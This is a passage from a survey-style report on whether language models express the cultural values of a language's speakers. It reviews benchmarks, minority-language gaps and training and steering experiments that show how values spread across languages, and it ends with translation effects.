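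A high score for a single country doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned anything about that country, because a country with fairly typical opinions is easy to match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States, 0.89 with Chile and only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar, and it was not especially close to China. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country, and this average matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

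### Does language skill bring local values?

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to its speakers' opinions, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, so instead of asking for a model's opinion, the researchers asked it to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write their replies. The prompts named no country; a prompt in Danish stood for a Danish user.

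Another model then marked each imagined reply as for or against, which gave a level of support for each topic. Rystrøm and colleagues ranked the topics by support and compared this ranking with the one in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 92 countries. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The team tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and three sizes of Gemma, Google's open model. Gemma models with better language skills were also more culturally aligned in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models were less culturally aligned.

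In Rystrøm and colleagues' study, a model's alignment with a population's values depended more on how consistent its answers were than on how well it knew the language. Repeated samples of real respondents from the same country agreed with each other at between 0.66 and 0.84. A model's own answers agreed less than that when the wording changed, and least outside English. The best-aligned models reached only about 0.4 agreement with any population.

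The team also checked whether each model's answers were closer to American opinion than to opinion in the countries where people natively speak the language. All six models leaned towards the United States in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The newer OpenAI models had less of this bias in Danish.

Three models per company are weak evidence for a trend, and the companies have since replaced all of them. The measure also compares only how topics rank by support, so a model that overstated support for every topic by 30 points could still get a perfect score. Most pairs of countries correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 on this measure, so a few topics can decide whether a model looks American or Danish. Still, models fluent in Danish did not reliably express Danish opinions, even though Danish has a state, a national broadcaster and far more text than Basque.

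### Debate statements in English and Chinese

People rarely type poll questions into chatbots. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) instead uses claims from Kialo, a website where people debate propositions such as "Organ donation should be mandatory". Dropping claims with few votes or no bearing on culture left 281 statements.

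Negru and colleagues scored each statement on the six dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who rated countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. For instance, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counts as −2 for individualism. The researchers then asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) to weigh the arguments and say whether they agreed.

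The American models broadly followed Hofstede's ratings for the United States, and the Chinese models followed those for China. For example, the American models' answers supported a ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese models' answers described them as a privilege that employers may grant. However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. Across the full set of statements, DeepSeek was close to the American models on several dimensions, in line with what Liu and colleagues found.

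Switching between English and Chinese made little difference to the values the models expressed. Most changes were too small to be statistically significant, and the clearest were in GPT and DeepSeek, on two dimensions each. Negru and colleagues concluded that the country where a model is made matters more than the language of the question. They suspect that models acquire these values during post-training.

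For a Basque speaker this would mean getting much the same opinions in Basque as in Spanish, but the evidence isn't strong. A shift as small as the one Liu and colleagues measured would be hard to detect here, since one of the dimensions rested on only 24 statements. No Chinese speaker checked the Google translations. The four tested models had also helped to link the statements to cultural dimensions, although people who checked a sample confirmed 95% of the links. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite result, that language is the strongest influence on the values models express. That study used a questionnaire, whereas Negru and colleagues had the models argue both sides first, which may make their answers depend less on the language.

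### 86,400 dilemmas

A model can easily agree with a principle, so some researchers make it choose between two courses of action. The largest such test across languages is C-Voices, from *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It is built around twelve "Chinese social values", including harmony, the rule of law, patriotism and honesty. The twelve are the "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012, so they are an official list and not a finding about what Chinese people believe.

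Xu and colleagues took topics from news reports in the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. A model turned each topic into a dilemma with two options, one that upholds a value and one that gives it up for personal or short-term gain. Graduate students threw out the bad dilemmas and kept 14,400 in Chinese. The team translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, for a total of 86,400 across the six languages, and had language students check the translations.

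They gave the dilemmas to four fairly small open models and measured how strongly each agreed with the option that upholds the value. The figures below are scores out of 100, averaged over all twelve values.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 94 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89 | 89 | 92 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 89 | 87 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 88 | 80 | 91 |

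None of the four models agreed with Chinese values most in Chinese, which suggests that they don't take on the culture of the language they are using. Mistral, which learned mainly from English text, agreed with them least in Chinese, most likely because it reads Chinese badly. The high scores elsewhere aren't surprising, because most people anywhere would pick honesty over cheating for gain. C-Voices is therefore a good test of whether a model behaves the same way in six languages, but it reveals little about whose values the model has.

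Xu and colleagues also changed the models' choices without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal numbers while it processed the options that uphold a value, subtracted the average for the opposing options, and added the difference back while the model answered new dilemmas. This raised agreement by about six points on average. The difference they computed from the Chinese dilemmas also worked in the other five languages, so a developer who adjusts a model's values in one large language may well change what it writes in smaller ones too.

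When the values a model expresses change with the language, they do not always become closer to those of the language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared how models and people judged dilemmas written separately in each language. The models' judgments varied by language but only partly matched the speakers' values.

### The moral of the story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had people and models read a story and say what its lesson was, a task closer to how values reach children. In Aesop's fable, the ant refuses to share its food with the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people who have plenty should share.

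Wu and Piper took a plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, such as Egypt, Korea and Brazil, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. The researchers replaced about 12% of the original morals because these looked as if an AI model had written them. Seven models then did the same task. Wu and Piper compared the results using software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and scores how close two sentences are in meaning.

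The morals GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer to a typical person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. But nearly all the models wrote morals that varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

The models also stated values that people left unsaid. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label every moral with any of ten basic values, such as security or kindness to others, from a widely used list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It found none of these values in 36% of the human morals, such as one reader's "Fate always finds you", compared with under 3% of the models'. With Gemini as the labeller, the shares were about 5% and 0.1%. The models favoured values that were common in the human morals, such as security, and neglected rarer ones such as power and pleasure.

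Some of this loss of variety is cultural, but probably not much of it. Morals written by two people who shared a language were only 0.011 more similar than morals written by two people who didn't, on a baseline of 0.42, so nearly all the variety in the human morals was between individuals. Wu and Piper acknowledge that, with three readers per story in each language, the study could easily have missed cultural differences. Its clearest finding is that the models leave out the ordinary disagreement between readers.

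In a separate survey with over 2,100 comparisons, readers preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people, including people from their own country. Among the human-written morals, they slightly preferred those from their own culture. If Greenlandic readers have the same taste, a publisher who tests AI-written lessons on them would hear few complaints, even if the lessons had become blander.

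### What exists in minority languages

Apart from a few regional speakers, everyone in the studies so far answered in a national language. No published test appears to compare models' answers in Basque, Welsh, Māori, Quechua or Saami with survey answers from speakers of those languages.

For Basque, some benchmarks test subjects related to values. *BertaQA* (2024) tests knowledge of Basque culture, such as which dialect people speak in the town of Eibar. It is similar to BLEnD, which Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) use in *Cross-Lingual Consensus* to test everyday cultural knowledge. Such knowledge differs from values, since a model can know that Basques hold rural sports contests without sharing anyone's view of them. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) includes tests of safety and social bias in Basque, and one of its models did clearly worse on them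 in Basque than in English. For Catalan, *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) tests whether models fall back on stereotypes about social groups in Spain.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of benchmarks that includes a value test in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. The value questions come from benchmarks written in Chinese. They were machine-translated, and bilingual linguists then corrected them line by line. On the group of safety tasks that includes these questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75 out of 100 in Tibetan, 71 in Mongolian and 83 in Uyghur. A high score in Tibetan means that the model gives the answers a Chinese benchmark counts as correct, but it can't show whether Tibetans would agree with them. A model that had completely adopted the dominant society's values would do very well.

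*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026), a Sri Lankan benchmark, came closer to including the country's Tamil-speaking minority. It drew on a survey offered in Tamil and English as well as Sinhala, the majority language, which 205 people answered. Its 1,000 questions are based on the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. The questions are only in Sinhala and English, because a Tamil version would have taken more resources than the first release had.

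Requiring majority support can exclude a value that everyone in a minority endorses. If Tamil speakers were a quarter of the respondents and all of them endorsed a value, but only 30% of the other respondents did, overall support would be 47.5% and the value would be excluded. Muthugala and colleagues recognise that their threshold may exclude values that are important but less widely shared.

Several newer benchmarks have the same problem because they define values at the national level. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), for example, tests models against Pancasila, the official state philosophy of Indonesia, a country with hundreds of regional languages. These benchmarks are a useful correction to American values, but for a minority they may replace those values with the values of the dominant culture in its own country.

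The lack of tests has a practical cause. According to Liu and colleagues, the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak as their first language. Welsh in the United Kingdom and Basque in Spain are far below that. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom would include about eight Welsh speakers, and an estimate from eight people could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

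Somebody would therefore have to survey the minority separately. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Yoruba, Malayalam, and English* (2024) gathered answers in Yoruba and Malayalam with an online form, which can be a cheap method, but volunteers who fill in a form are not a random sample. Catalonia could add a dozen questions on values to its official language survey, and developers could then compare models' answers in Catalan with the results.

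### When a bad model looks well aligned

Even with such a survey, a benchmark could mislead. In the invented example, a model that hardly understands the community's language and picks answers at random would say yes half the time, 20 points from the community's rate. The fluent model, which said yes 40% of the time, was 30 points away. The benchmark would therefore rank the model that answers at random as more faithful to the community's values.

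Poor model quality can be mistaken for a difference in values between languages, and this risk is serious in the languages where models are weakest. In Wu and Piper's study, the morals expressed by two of the smaller models varied more between languages than people's did, but they also matched people's morals less closely, so Wu and Piper attributed the variation to poor quality. Rystrøm and colleagues guard against the problem by questioning a model repeatedly and measuring whether its answers are consistent. Without this step, the results of a minority-language benchmark would be hard to interpret.

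Translation can also create false differences, as Ostler's example of "insuffisant" and "inadequate" suggests. A researcher using a machine translation into Quechua could easily mistake an error in the question for a difference in values. Wu and Piper found no sign that machine translation made people's morals more or less alike, but all 14 of their languages have good translation systems. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reduces the risk by using political statements that already existed in several languages.

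### Ticking a box and writing a letter

Most survey-based tests make the model choose from fixed options, but people mostly use models to write. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values models favour in short responses are inconsistent with those they favour in longer ones. Muthugala and colleagues also found a difference between formats after giving one model, Aya Expanse, extra training on explanations of Sri Lankan values. It became the best of their models at explaining values in English, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 73% to 57%. They suspect that the model had learned to explain values but not to pick a label.

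Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, nearly equivalent questions about family and got different answers depending on whether the question said "important" or "unimportant". Johnson's benchmark therefore averages over several phrasings of each question. The average is steadier, but it may not match the answer someone gets when they ask a chatbot for advice using a single phrasing.

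People are inconsistent too, and pollsters know that wording affects their answers. But the usual theories treat a person's values as fairly stable across situations, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, doubts that this holds for models. A benchmark score then describes a model only under certain prompts. *Culture is Everywhere* (Cha and colleagues, 2025) goes further and objects to multiple-choice tests of culture in general, because they treat culture as a set of fixed facts or values and ignore how people live it. It calls for communities to help design the tests. For a language like Manegacha, which people rarely write, having speakers judge spoken replies would in any case make more sense than a questionnaire.

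### Which people count as the community

National averages almost inevitably hide the views of minorities. Suppose the community in the invented example makes up 5% of the country. The national figure is then 32% yes, only 8 points from the model's 40%. A researcher who used the national figure would report that the model represents the country quite well. If a developer then got the model to say yes 70% of the time in the community's language, its score against the national figure would get worse.

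A community's own average can similarly hide differences within it. The 70% could come from 90% of older speakers and 50% of younger ones, and a model that matched the average would match neither group. People also differed in a study by Negru and colleagues, in which four people rated what the same statements implied about culture on a scale from −2 to +2. On individualism, two raters were on average 1.2 points apart.

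It is also unclear what matching a survey figure of 70% would mean for one person, since a survey describes a population. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move closer to her mother gets one reply. A model that randomly said yes to 70% of users and no to the rest would get a perfect score but give poor advice. It would do better to tell her that most people around her would probably move but many wouldn't, and to explain each side's reasons.

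### When the same answer in every language is better

Benchmarks of cultural alignment tend to treat differences between a model's answers in different languages as good and sameness as a failure. But a model should not be more tolerant in one language than in another of a man hitting his wife, whatever surveys of the speakers find, and its answer on whether a vaccine works should not depend on the language either.

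*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces X-Value, a set of 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first decided whether each issue was one of consensus, with a common standard in law, science or ethics, or one of pluralism, where people reasonably differ. A good answer on a consensus issue follows that standard. On an issue of pluralism, a good answer includes the main viewpoints, avoids pushing one of them, and respects local law and feeling.

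The difficulty is who sorts the issues. Chen and colleagues give the example of gay rights, which many Americans see as a matter of individual rights and many people in Arab countries see as a violation of morality. Classifying gay rights as a matter of consensus would prejudge that disagreement. The paper's annotators sorted the issues and several large models rechecked the answers that passed, so a minority community has no more say in the sorting than it has in the World Values Survey.

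Expressing the same values in every language has a further advantage for minority languages, because their speakers are nearly always bilingual. A Basque woman who asks about abortion in Basque and then in Spanish has the same opinion both times. If the model became more traditional when she switched to Basque, that would amount to guessing her views from her language, which many young people in Bilbao would find insulting. It could also make Basque seem like the language of old-fashioned people, much as Icelandic teenagers associate Icelandic with schoolwork.

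This argument works best when the shared answer is a fair account of the disagreement, and badly when it is only one society's opinion, which is what Rystrøm and colleagues found in English and mostly in Dutch. A model that gives the same answer in 14 languages, that adult children should put their careers first, is consistent, but communities that think otherwise still get advice based on another society's values.

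## Training experiments: how dominant values spread across languages

Negru and colleagues suspected that models acquire their values during post-training, but tested only finished models. Other researchers have studied training directly, either by counting what the data contains or by changing one step of training and comparing a model's answers in several languages before and after.

### Where culture drops out of the data

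In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had an AI model label 5.6 million items from ten public datasets that developers use to train and test language models. The model marked an item as cultural if it involved traditions, attitudes, manners or stereotypes, or if it merely had a cultural setting, such as an arithmetic problem about the cost of a wedding in rupees.

| Training stage | Dataset | Share marked as cultural |
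|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX, cleaned web pages | 65% |
| Instruction examples | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference ratings | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning practice | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel, although the share rises between the instruction data and the preference data. Much of the overall fall comes from a change in subject matter. Maths makes up about 42% of the instruction items they labelled and 89% of the reasoning items, and maths problems rarely involve culture. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% for web pages, 49% for instructions and 36% for preference items.

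Some of that fall may come from the method. The model labelled whole web pages, but for the later stages it labelled only the user's request, without the reply. A long page about lentils is more likely to mention Ethiopia than a request for a lentil recipe is. The web sample had 100,000 English pages and about 10,000 from each other language, so its share of English was far lower than in real pretraining text. The labelling instructions also counted translation requests as cultural, and nearly 95% of them got the label.

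People found the labelling hard too. Three native speakers in each of several languages labelled 100 items, and their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. These problems could hardly explain the gap between 65% and less than 1%, but the difference between 12% and 18% may mean little. Most of the labelled items concerned facts or settings rather than attitudes, so the funnel is better evidence about cultural knowledge than about values.

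Sahu and colleagues then tested whether more cultural data would help. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, kept the 15% with a cultural label, and used them to further train Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. The model got 0.2 points better at judging etiquette in different countries, 0.8 points worse on everyday local knowledge and 5 points worse at maths. In a second test they kept all the data and added the labels to it. This raised the etiquette score by 8 points compared with the same data without labels, but local knowledge still fell by a point. That isn't surprising, since every prompt was translated from English, and translation doesn't add what speakers of the other languages know.

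### One answer in every language

Developers want a model to be able to use in Korean what it learned in English. Cross-lingual alignment, which is training or steering that makes a model treat the same content alike in different languages, helps with this. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) investigates its side effects. Some answers should be the same in every language, such as the percentage of water in the human body, but others should differ. A model asked in Greek for the emergency number should answer 112, not 911.

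Han and colleagues therefore measured two changes in a model's accuracy. Transfer is the change on Global MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions translated into many languages. Localization is the change on BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in particular places, such as what people eat. The researchers removed phrases like "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions so that the language was the model's only clue to the place.

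The researchers started from the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Three of their four methods used 6,000 English questions and answers translated with Google Translate.

| Method | What it does | Change on Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | Trains on the translated questions and answers | +0.9 points |
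| Middle-layer alignment | Also makes the model's internal numbers for a sentence and its translation more alike | +2.3 |
| Cross-lingual optimization | Also rewards the model for answering in the language of the question | +1.9 |
| English steering | Shifts the internal numbers towards those for English while the model answers, with no training | +0.3 |

All four methods lowered accuracy on BLEnD. Cross-lingual optimization lowered it the most, by 3.4 points, and multilingual instruction tuning lowered it the least. Rewarding Korean answers to Korean questions made the model worse at questions about Korea, plausibly because those answers were translated from English and the model was learning to give an English speaker's answer in Korean. Consistent with this, about 40% of the BLEnD questions included the typical American or British answer as an option, and as training went on, the models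 chose that option more often when asked in other languages.

### What steering could recover

Han and colleagues tested whether the training had destroyed the local knowledge or only hidden it. They used the same kind of steering as Xu and colleagues did with Chinese values, but computed the adjustment from questions with and without a phrase such as "in Greece". Steering after instruction tuning raised accuracy on BLEnD from 46.9% to 48.1%, so some of the knowledge was still there.

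Gemma 12B processes text in 48 successive layers. Steering towards English helped most at layer 20, and steering towards local answers helped most at layer 28. At layer 28 the two adjustments point in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding one has little effect on the other. Han and colleagues applied each adjustment at the layer where it helped most, which improved both transfer and localization.

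Steering did not recover all of the loss. The two methods that improved transfer most left models that responded less to steering and still chose American and British answers more often than the original model did. Han and colleagues concluded that alignment irretrievably removes some cultural nuance. That may be too strong, because they tried only one way of recovering it.

The experiment is indirect evidence about values, because emergency numbers and most BLEnD answers are facts. It also assumes that a language identifies one country, which is often false for minority languages. For example, the answer to a question in Basque about income tax differs between Bilbao, in Spain, and Bayonne, in France.

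In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) treat the same behaviour as a fault. In their example, a model answers a British user with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They trained models to be more consistent, and found the inconsistency greater in lower-resource languages such as Indonesian and Persian. A model can adapt to a user's culture and still be consistent across languages if it knows where the user lives. Language is a reasonable clue to the user's culture only when the model doesn't know that.

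### Better knowledge in the local language, and worse answers

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, also found local knowledge that models have trouble using. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions were general, and others came from local exams and benchmarks and concerned local culture. They then calculated

knowledge advantage = (local − English, on cultural questions) − (local − English, on general questions)

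The second bracket measures how much worse the model is at the language in general, and subtracting it leaves whatever the local language contributes to cultural questions. The scores are on a logarithmic scale. In Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least data, the average general score was 1.22 lower than in English, so the odds of a right answer were about 30% as high. On cultural questions the gap was 0.27. The knowledge advantage was therefore −0.27 − (−1.22), or 0.95 in favour of the local language. This advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

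The subtraction assumes that a model's weak Telugu hurts its answers about festivals as much as its answers about physics, which is hard to check. Without the subtraction, most models still answer questions about Telugu culture slightly better in English, which gives Telugu speakers the kind of incentive to switch languages that Chang described for Hakka. But the strongest models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly answered cultural questions better in the local language.

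The problem is clearer in smaller models. Sahu and colleagues report Tiny Aya's accuracy on BLEnD before they trained it further, with the same questions in two languages:

| Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| China | 43% | 50% (Chinese) |
| Spain | 38% | 46% (Spanish) |
| West Java, Indonesia | 29% | 16% (Sundanese) |
| Assam, India | 33% | 8% (Assamese) |

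Sundanese and Assamese each have millions of speakers but are minority languages nationally. Tiny Aya contained some information about life in Assam but could hardly use it in Assamese.

### Political opinions trained in English

Franziska Weeber, Tanise Ceron and Sebastian Padó came closest to testing how values spread, in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. They discarded nine models whose answers depended too much on the wording. The other six gave similar, mostly left-leaning answers in all five languages, although the German, Spanish and Italian answers were somewhat more in favour of protecting the environment.

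If a model gives similar answers in different languages, it could be drawing on one shared set of opinions, or on separate sets that happen to agree. To tell which, Weeber and colleagues used training in English only to change models' opinions, then checked whether their answers in other languages changed too. They trained two models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to agree with left-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and disagree with right-wing ones, and trained separate copies to do the reverse.

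They used a common form of preference training called direct preference optimization. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training reduces

loss = −log σ(β · (g₊ − g₋))

where g₊ is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and g₋ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Nothing in the formula limits the change to the language of the examples, and languages share most of a model's parameters.

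Training on 20,000 English examples shifted the models' opinions almost equally in all five languages. Their positions moved in the intended direction on most issues, and further to the right than to the left because they had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and Llama showed only one, on the welfare state after right-wing training. When the researchers had the models write opinionated summaries instead of answering multiple-choice questions, the right-trained models still mostly leaned left, but less than before.

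This is good evidence that opinions taught in one language spread to others, but it covers only two small models and five large European languages. The paper also cites a study by Rochelle Choenni and colleagues in which the effects of further training differed across twelve languages, so the uniform shift may not hold for every subject or group of languages.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports a smaller but similar result about moral answers. Researchers trained a model on English examples and tested its compassion with 30 questions in English and 84 in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Training on examples of general helpfulness made its answers less compassionate in the other languages as well as in English, while training on computer code did not. English training data with no political or moral purpose can therefore affect a model's moral answers in other languages.

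It is less clear which stage of post-training matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that the instruction examples generally set their values, while preference training with popular datasets rarely changed them. This is compatible with the manifesto experiment, because the preferred and rejected answers there differed only in politics. In ordinary preference data, the two answers probably often express the same values and differ in clarity or usefulness. If so, the instruction examples deserve the most attention, and in smaller languages many of them are translated from English.

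### Models built for one country or language

Several countries are building their own models, partly to avoid foreign values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones by placing them on a map of world values based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. With plain English questions, the average American was closer to the average Indian on this map than any of the Indian models was.

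They also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion and none towards Indian opinion. Asking in Hindi tilted two of them slightly towards India.

One of those questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Among Indians, 53% called it good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M, the largest of the Indian models, chose "very bad" 98% of the time. Only 63% of Americans gave that answer, so the model didn't match American opinion either. Many developers would also be unwilling to make a chatbot endorse military rule for half its users, even to match the survey.

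Local training improved models' knowledge much less in India than in the Basque Country. In *BertaQA*, Julen Etxaniz and colleagues tested Latxa, a family of models made by further pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on Basque text, with questions about Basque culture and general subjects. Agarwal and colleagues asked four Indian models, and the global models they were based on, about Indian and American culture.

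| Starting model | After local training | Local culture | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Latxa (Basque) | 49% → 63% | 78% → 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra (Hindi) | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata (Hindi) | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta (Hindi and eight others) | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M (Hindi and nine others) | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

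The questions about Basque culture were in English, so what Latxa learned from Basque text carried over into English. The paper calls this the first solid evidence of knowledge transfer from a low-resource language to a high-resource one. Latxa did even better on Basque culture when the questions were asked in Basque.

The difference most likely comes from the data. Latxa was trained on publicly available Basque text of decent quality, most of it news written by Basque journalists for Basque readers. Gajendra and Airavata were trained on instruction examples machine-translated from English into Hindi. The comparison is rough, because the tests differ and the Indian one had only 46 questions on India. Sarvam-M's accuracy on questions about Indian etiquette also fell, from 61% to 35%.

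Other tests of local models have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that models adapted to Greek and Polish had better access to local knowledge than general models did, while one for Persian and one for Arabic had slightly worse access. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models built for particular countries showed less cultural awareness than global ones. Some looked safe when users tried to get harmful answers, but only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent.

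None of this tests whether local text changes a model's values. The nearest evidence is Krutrim-2, apparently an Indian model trained from scratch, which leaned clearly towards American opinion in Agarwal and colleagues' test. Controlling the whole training process therefore isn't enough to give a model local values if most of the text still comes from elsewhere.

### Instructions written by speakers

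The Aya Dataset is the best-known attempt to replace translated instructions. Volunteers wrote questions and answers in more than 60 languages. One prompt asks about the Baisakh Purnima festival and visits to Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of the prompts volunteers wrote from scratch, compared with 12% of the ordinary instruction data. They also found that adding languages to a dataset increases the number of places mentioned but not the share of cultural content, which depends more on who writes the examples.

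It is harder to say how much this changes a finished model. Aya Expanse, whose training data includes a large amount of genuinely multilingual text, still leaned towards American opinion in Agarwal and colleagues' test. But it also learned from a great deal of other data, and none of these studies trained the same model with and without the volunteers' examples. A small amount of local writing may have too little influence to offset the rest of the training data.

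Asking community members to rate answers, as in ordinary preference training, might not help much either. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected data from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They argue that a person's choice between two answers depends on qualities such as fluency as well as on whether the person agrees with them. This would be a serious problem in Basque, because a rater may well prefer an answer in good Basque with advice that suits Madrid to one in clumsy Basque with advice that suits a Basque village. The model would then learn to give the advice for Madrid.

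Yao and colleagues asked participants which values should come first in a given situation and had them write a response. They found that answers to general value questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, and that using only some subgroups of a community shifted the estimates. They recruited over 150 people per community, and many minority-language communities could provide that many participants.

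Yao and colleagues' way of choosing questions would work less well for Manegacha speakers. Before showing participants a question, they had AI models answer it while playing members of different cultures, and they dropped the question if the answers did not differ enough. A model that knows almost nothing about Manegacha speakers would probably answer for them much as it does for Tibetans, so the questions that set the two communities apart would be dropped.

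### Languages with very little data

None of these experiments tested what happens to values in an endangered language, and the results suggest two different predictions. Weeber and colleagues expect that the less text a model has seen in a language, the less likely it is to behave differently in that language than in English. By that reasoning, a model's answers in Greenlandic would reflect its English opinions even more reliably than its answers in German would.

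*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that values trained in English fully carry over to other languages. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in one of eleven languages at a time, then tested each model in all eleven. Much of the improvement carried over, but less of it did to Swahili and Telugu, which gained more from training in the language itself. If values behave like skills, English post-training might only partly carry over to Greenlandic. The model's answers in Greenlandic would then reflect some mixture of what it absorbed in pretraining and error.

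It is also unclear whether safety training in English works equally well in all languages. *Pak3H* (2026), a paper on Urdu, cites a study in which English-only preference training cut one model's rate of toxic output from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. But the paper notes that such studies report averages and don't check languages that have little data and are culturally distant from English.

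In some places, the main concern may also be a dominant language other than English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, training in English was often not what helped another language most, and for some models, training in Bengali helped Chinese most. Spanish might influence Basque more than English does, and Danish might do the same for Greenlandic. Nobody seems to have repeated the manifesto experiment with Spanish manifestos and tested the models in Basque, Catalan and Galician, though this would take fairly few resources.

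The encouraging Basque result will be hard to repeat for smaller languages. Latxa's makers had a large body of real Basque text, whereas the web pages labelled Yiddish or Lombard provide no equivalent for those languages. For a language that people rarely write, such as Manegacha, any values in a model's output would have to come from other languages.

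## Translation tests: what happens to the values in a source text

When a model writes a story from scratch, the story's values come from the model's training. A translation starts from a text that already expresses values, so researchers can compare the two versions and look for changes. Whoever chooses the texts to translate also chooses whose values readers encounter, and the translation can then lose some of those values or add new ones.

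In the invented story from east Greenland, a hunter shares his seal with the neighbours before his family eats. An English translator could write that he "invited the neighbours to dinner", which a child in London would understand, but this would turn a duty into hospitality. The translator could instead keep the sharing as it was, even if the child finds it odd. Lawrence Venuti, an American translation scholar, uses the term domestication for adapting a text to its readers and foreignization for keeping its strangeness. He criticised English-language publishers for preferring domesticated translations that read as if they had been written in English.

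The best approach for protecting a small culture depends on the direction of translation. Domestication removes Greenlandic norms from a Greenlandic story translated for English readers, but adds some to an English story translated for Greenlandic readers. This fits Cronin's view that translation that deliberately keeps a text foreign suits majority languages better than minority ones.

### Which texts people translate

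A perfectly faithful translation preserves the values expressed in the original. If most of what AI translates into Basque was written in English or Spanish, more accurate translation will reproduce English and Spanish values more accurately in Basque. Nobody appears to have counted which texts AI systems translate into and out of minority languages, so the size of this effect is hard to estimate.

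Even the standard tests begin in English. FLORES+, which Meta developed to test translation for low-resource languages, consists of 1,012 English sentences from Wikimedia's news, children's and travel sites. Translators put these into about 200 languages, including Basque. Using it to test Basque-to-English translation therefore measures how well a system can recover English text from its Basque translation. Text originally written in Basque, such as a folk song or a village newsletter, might be much harder to translate.

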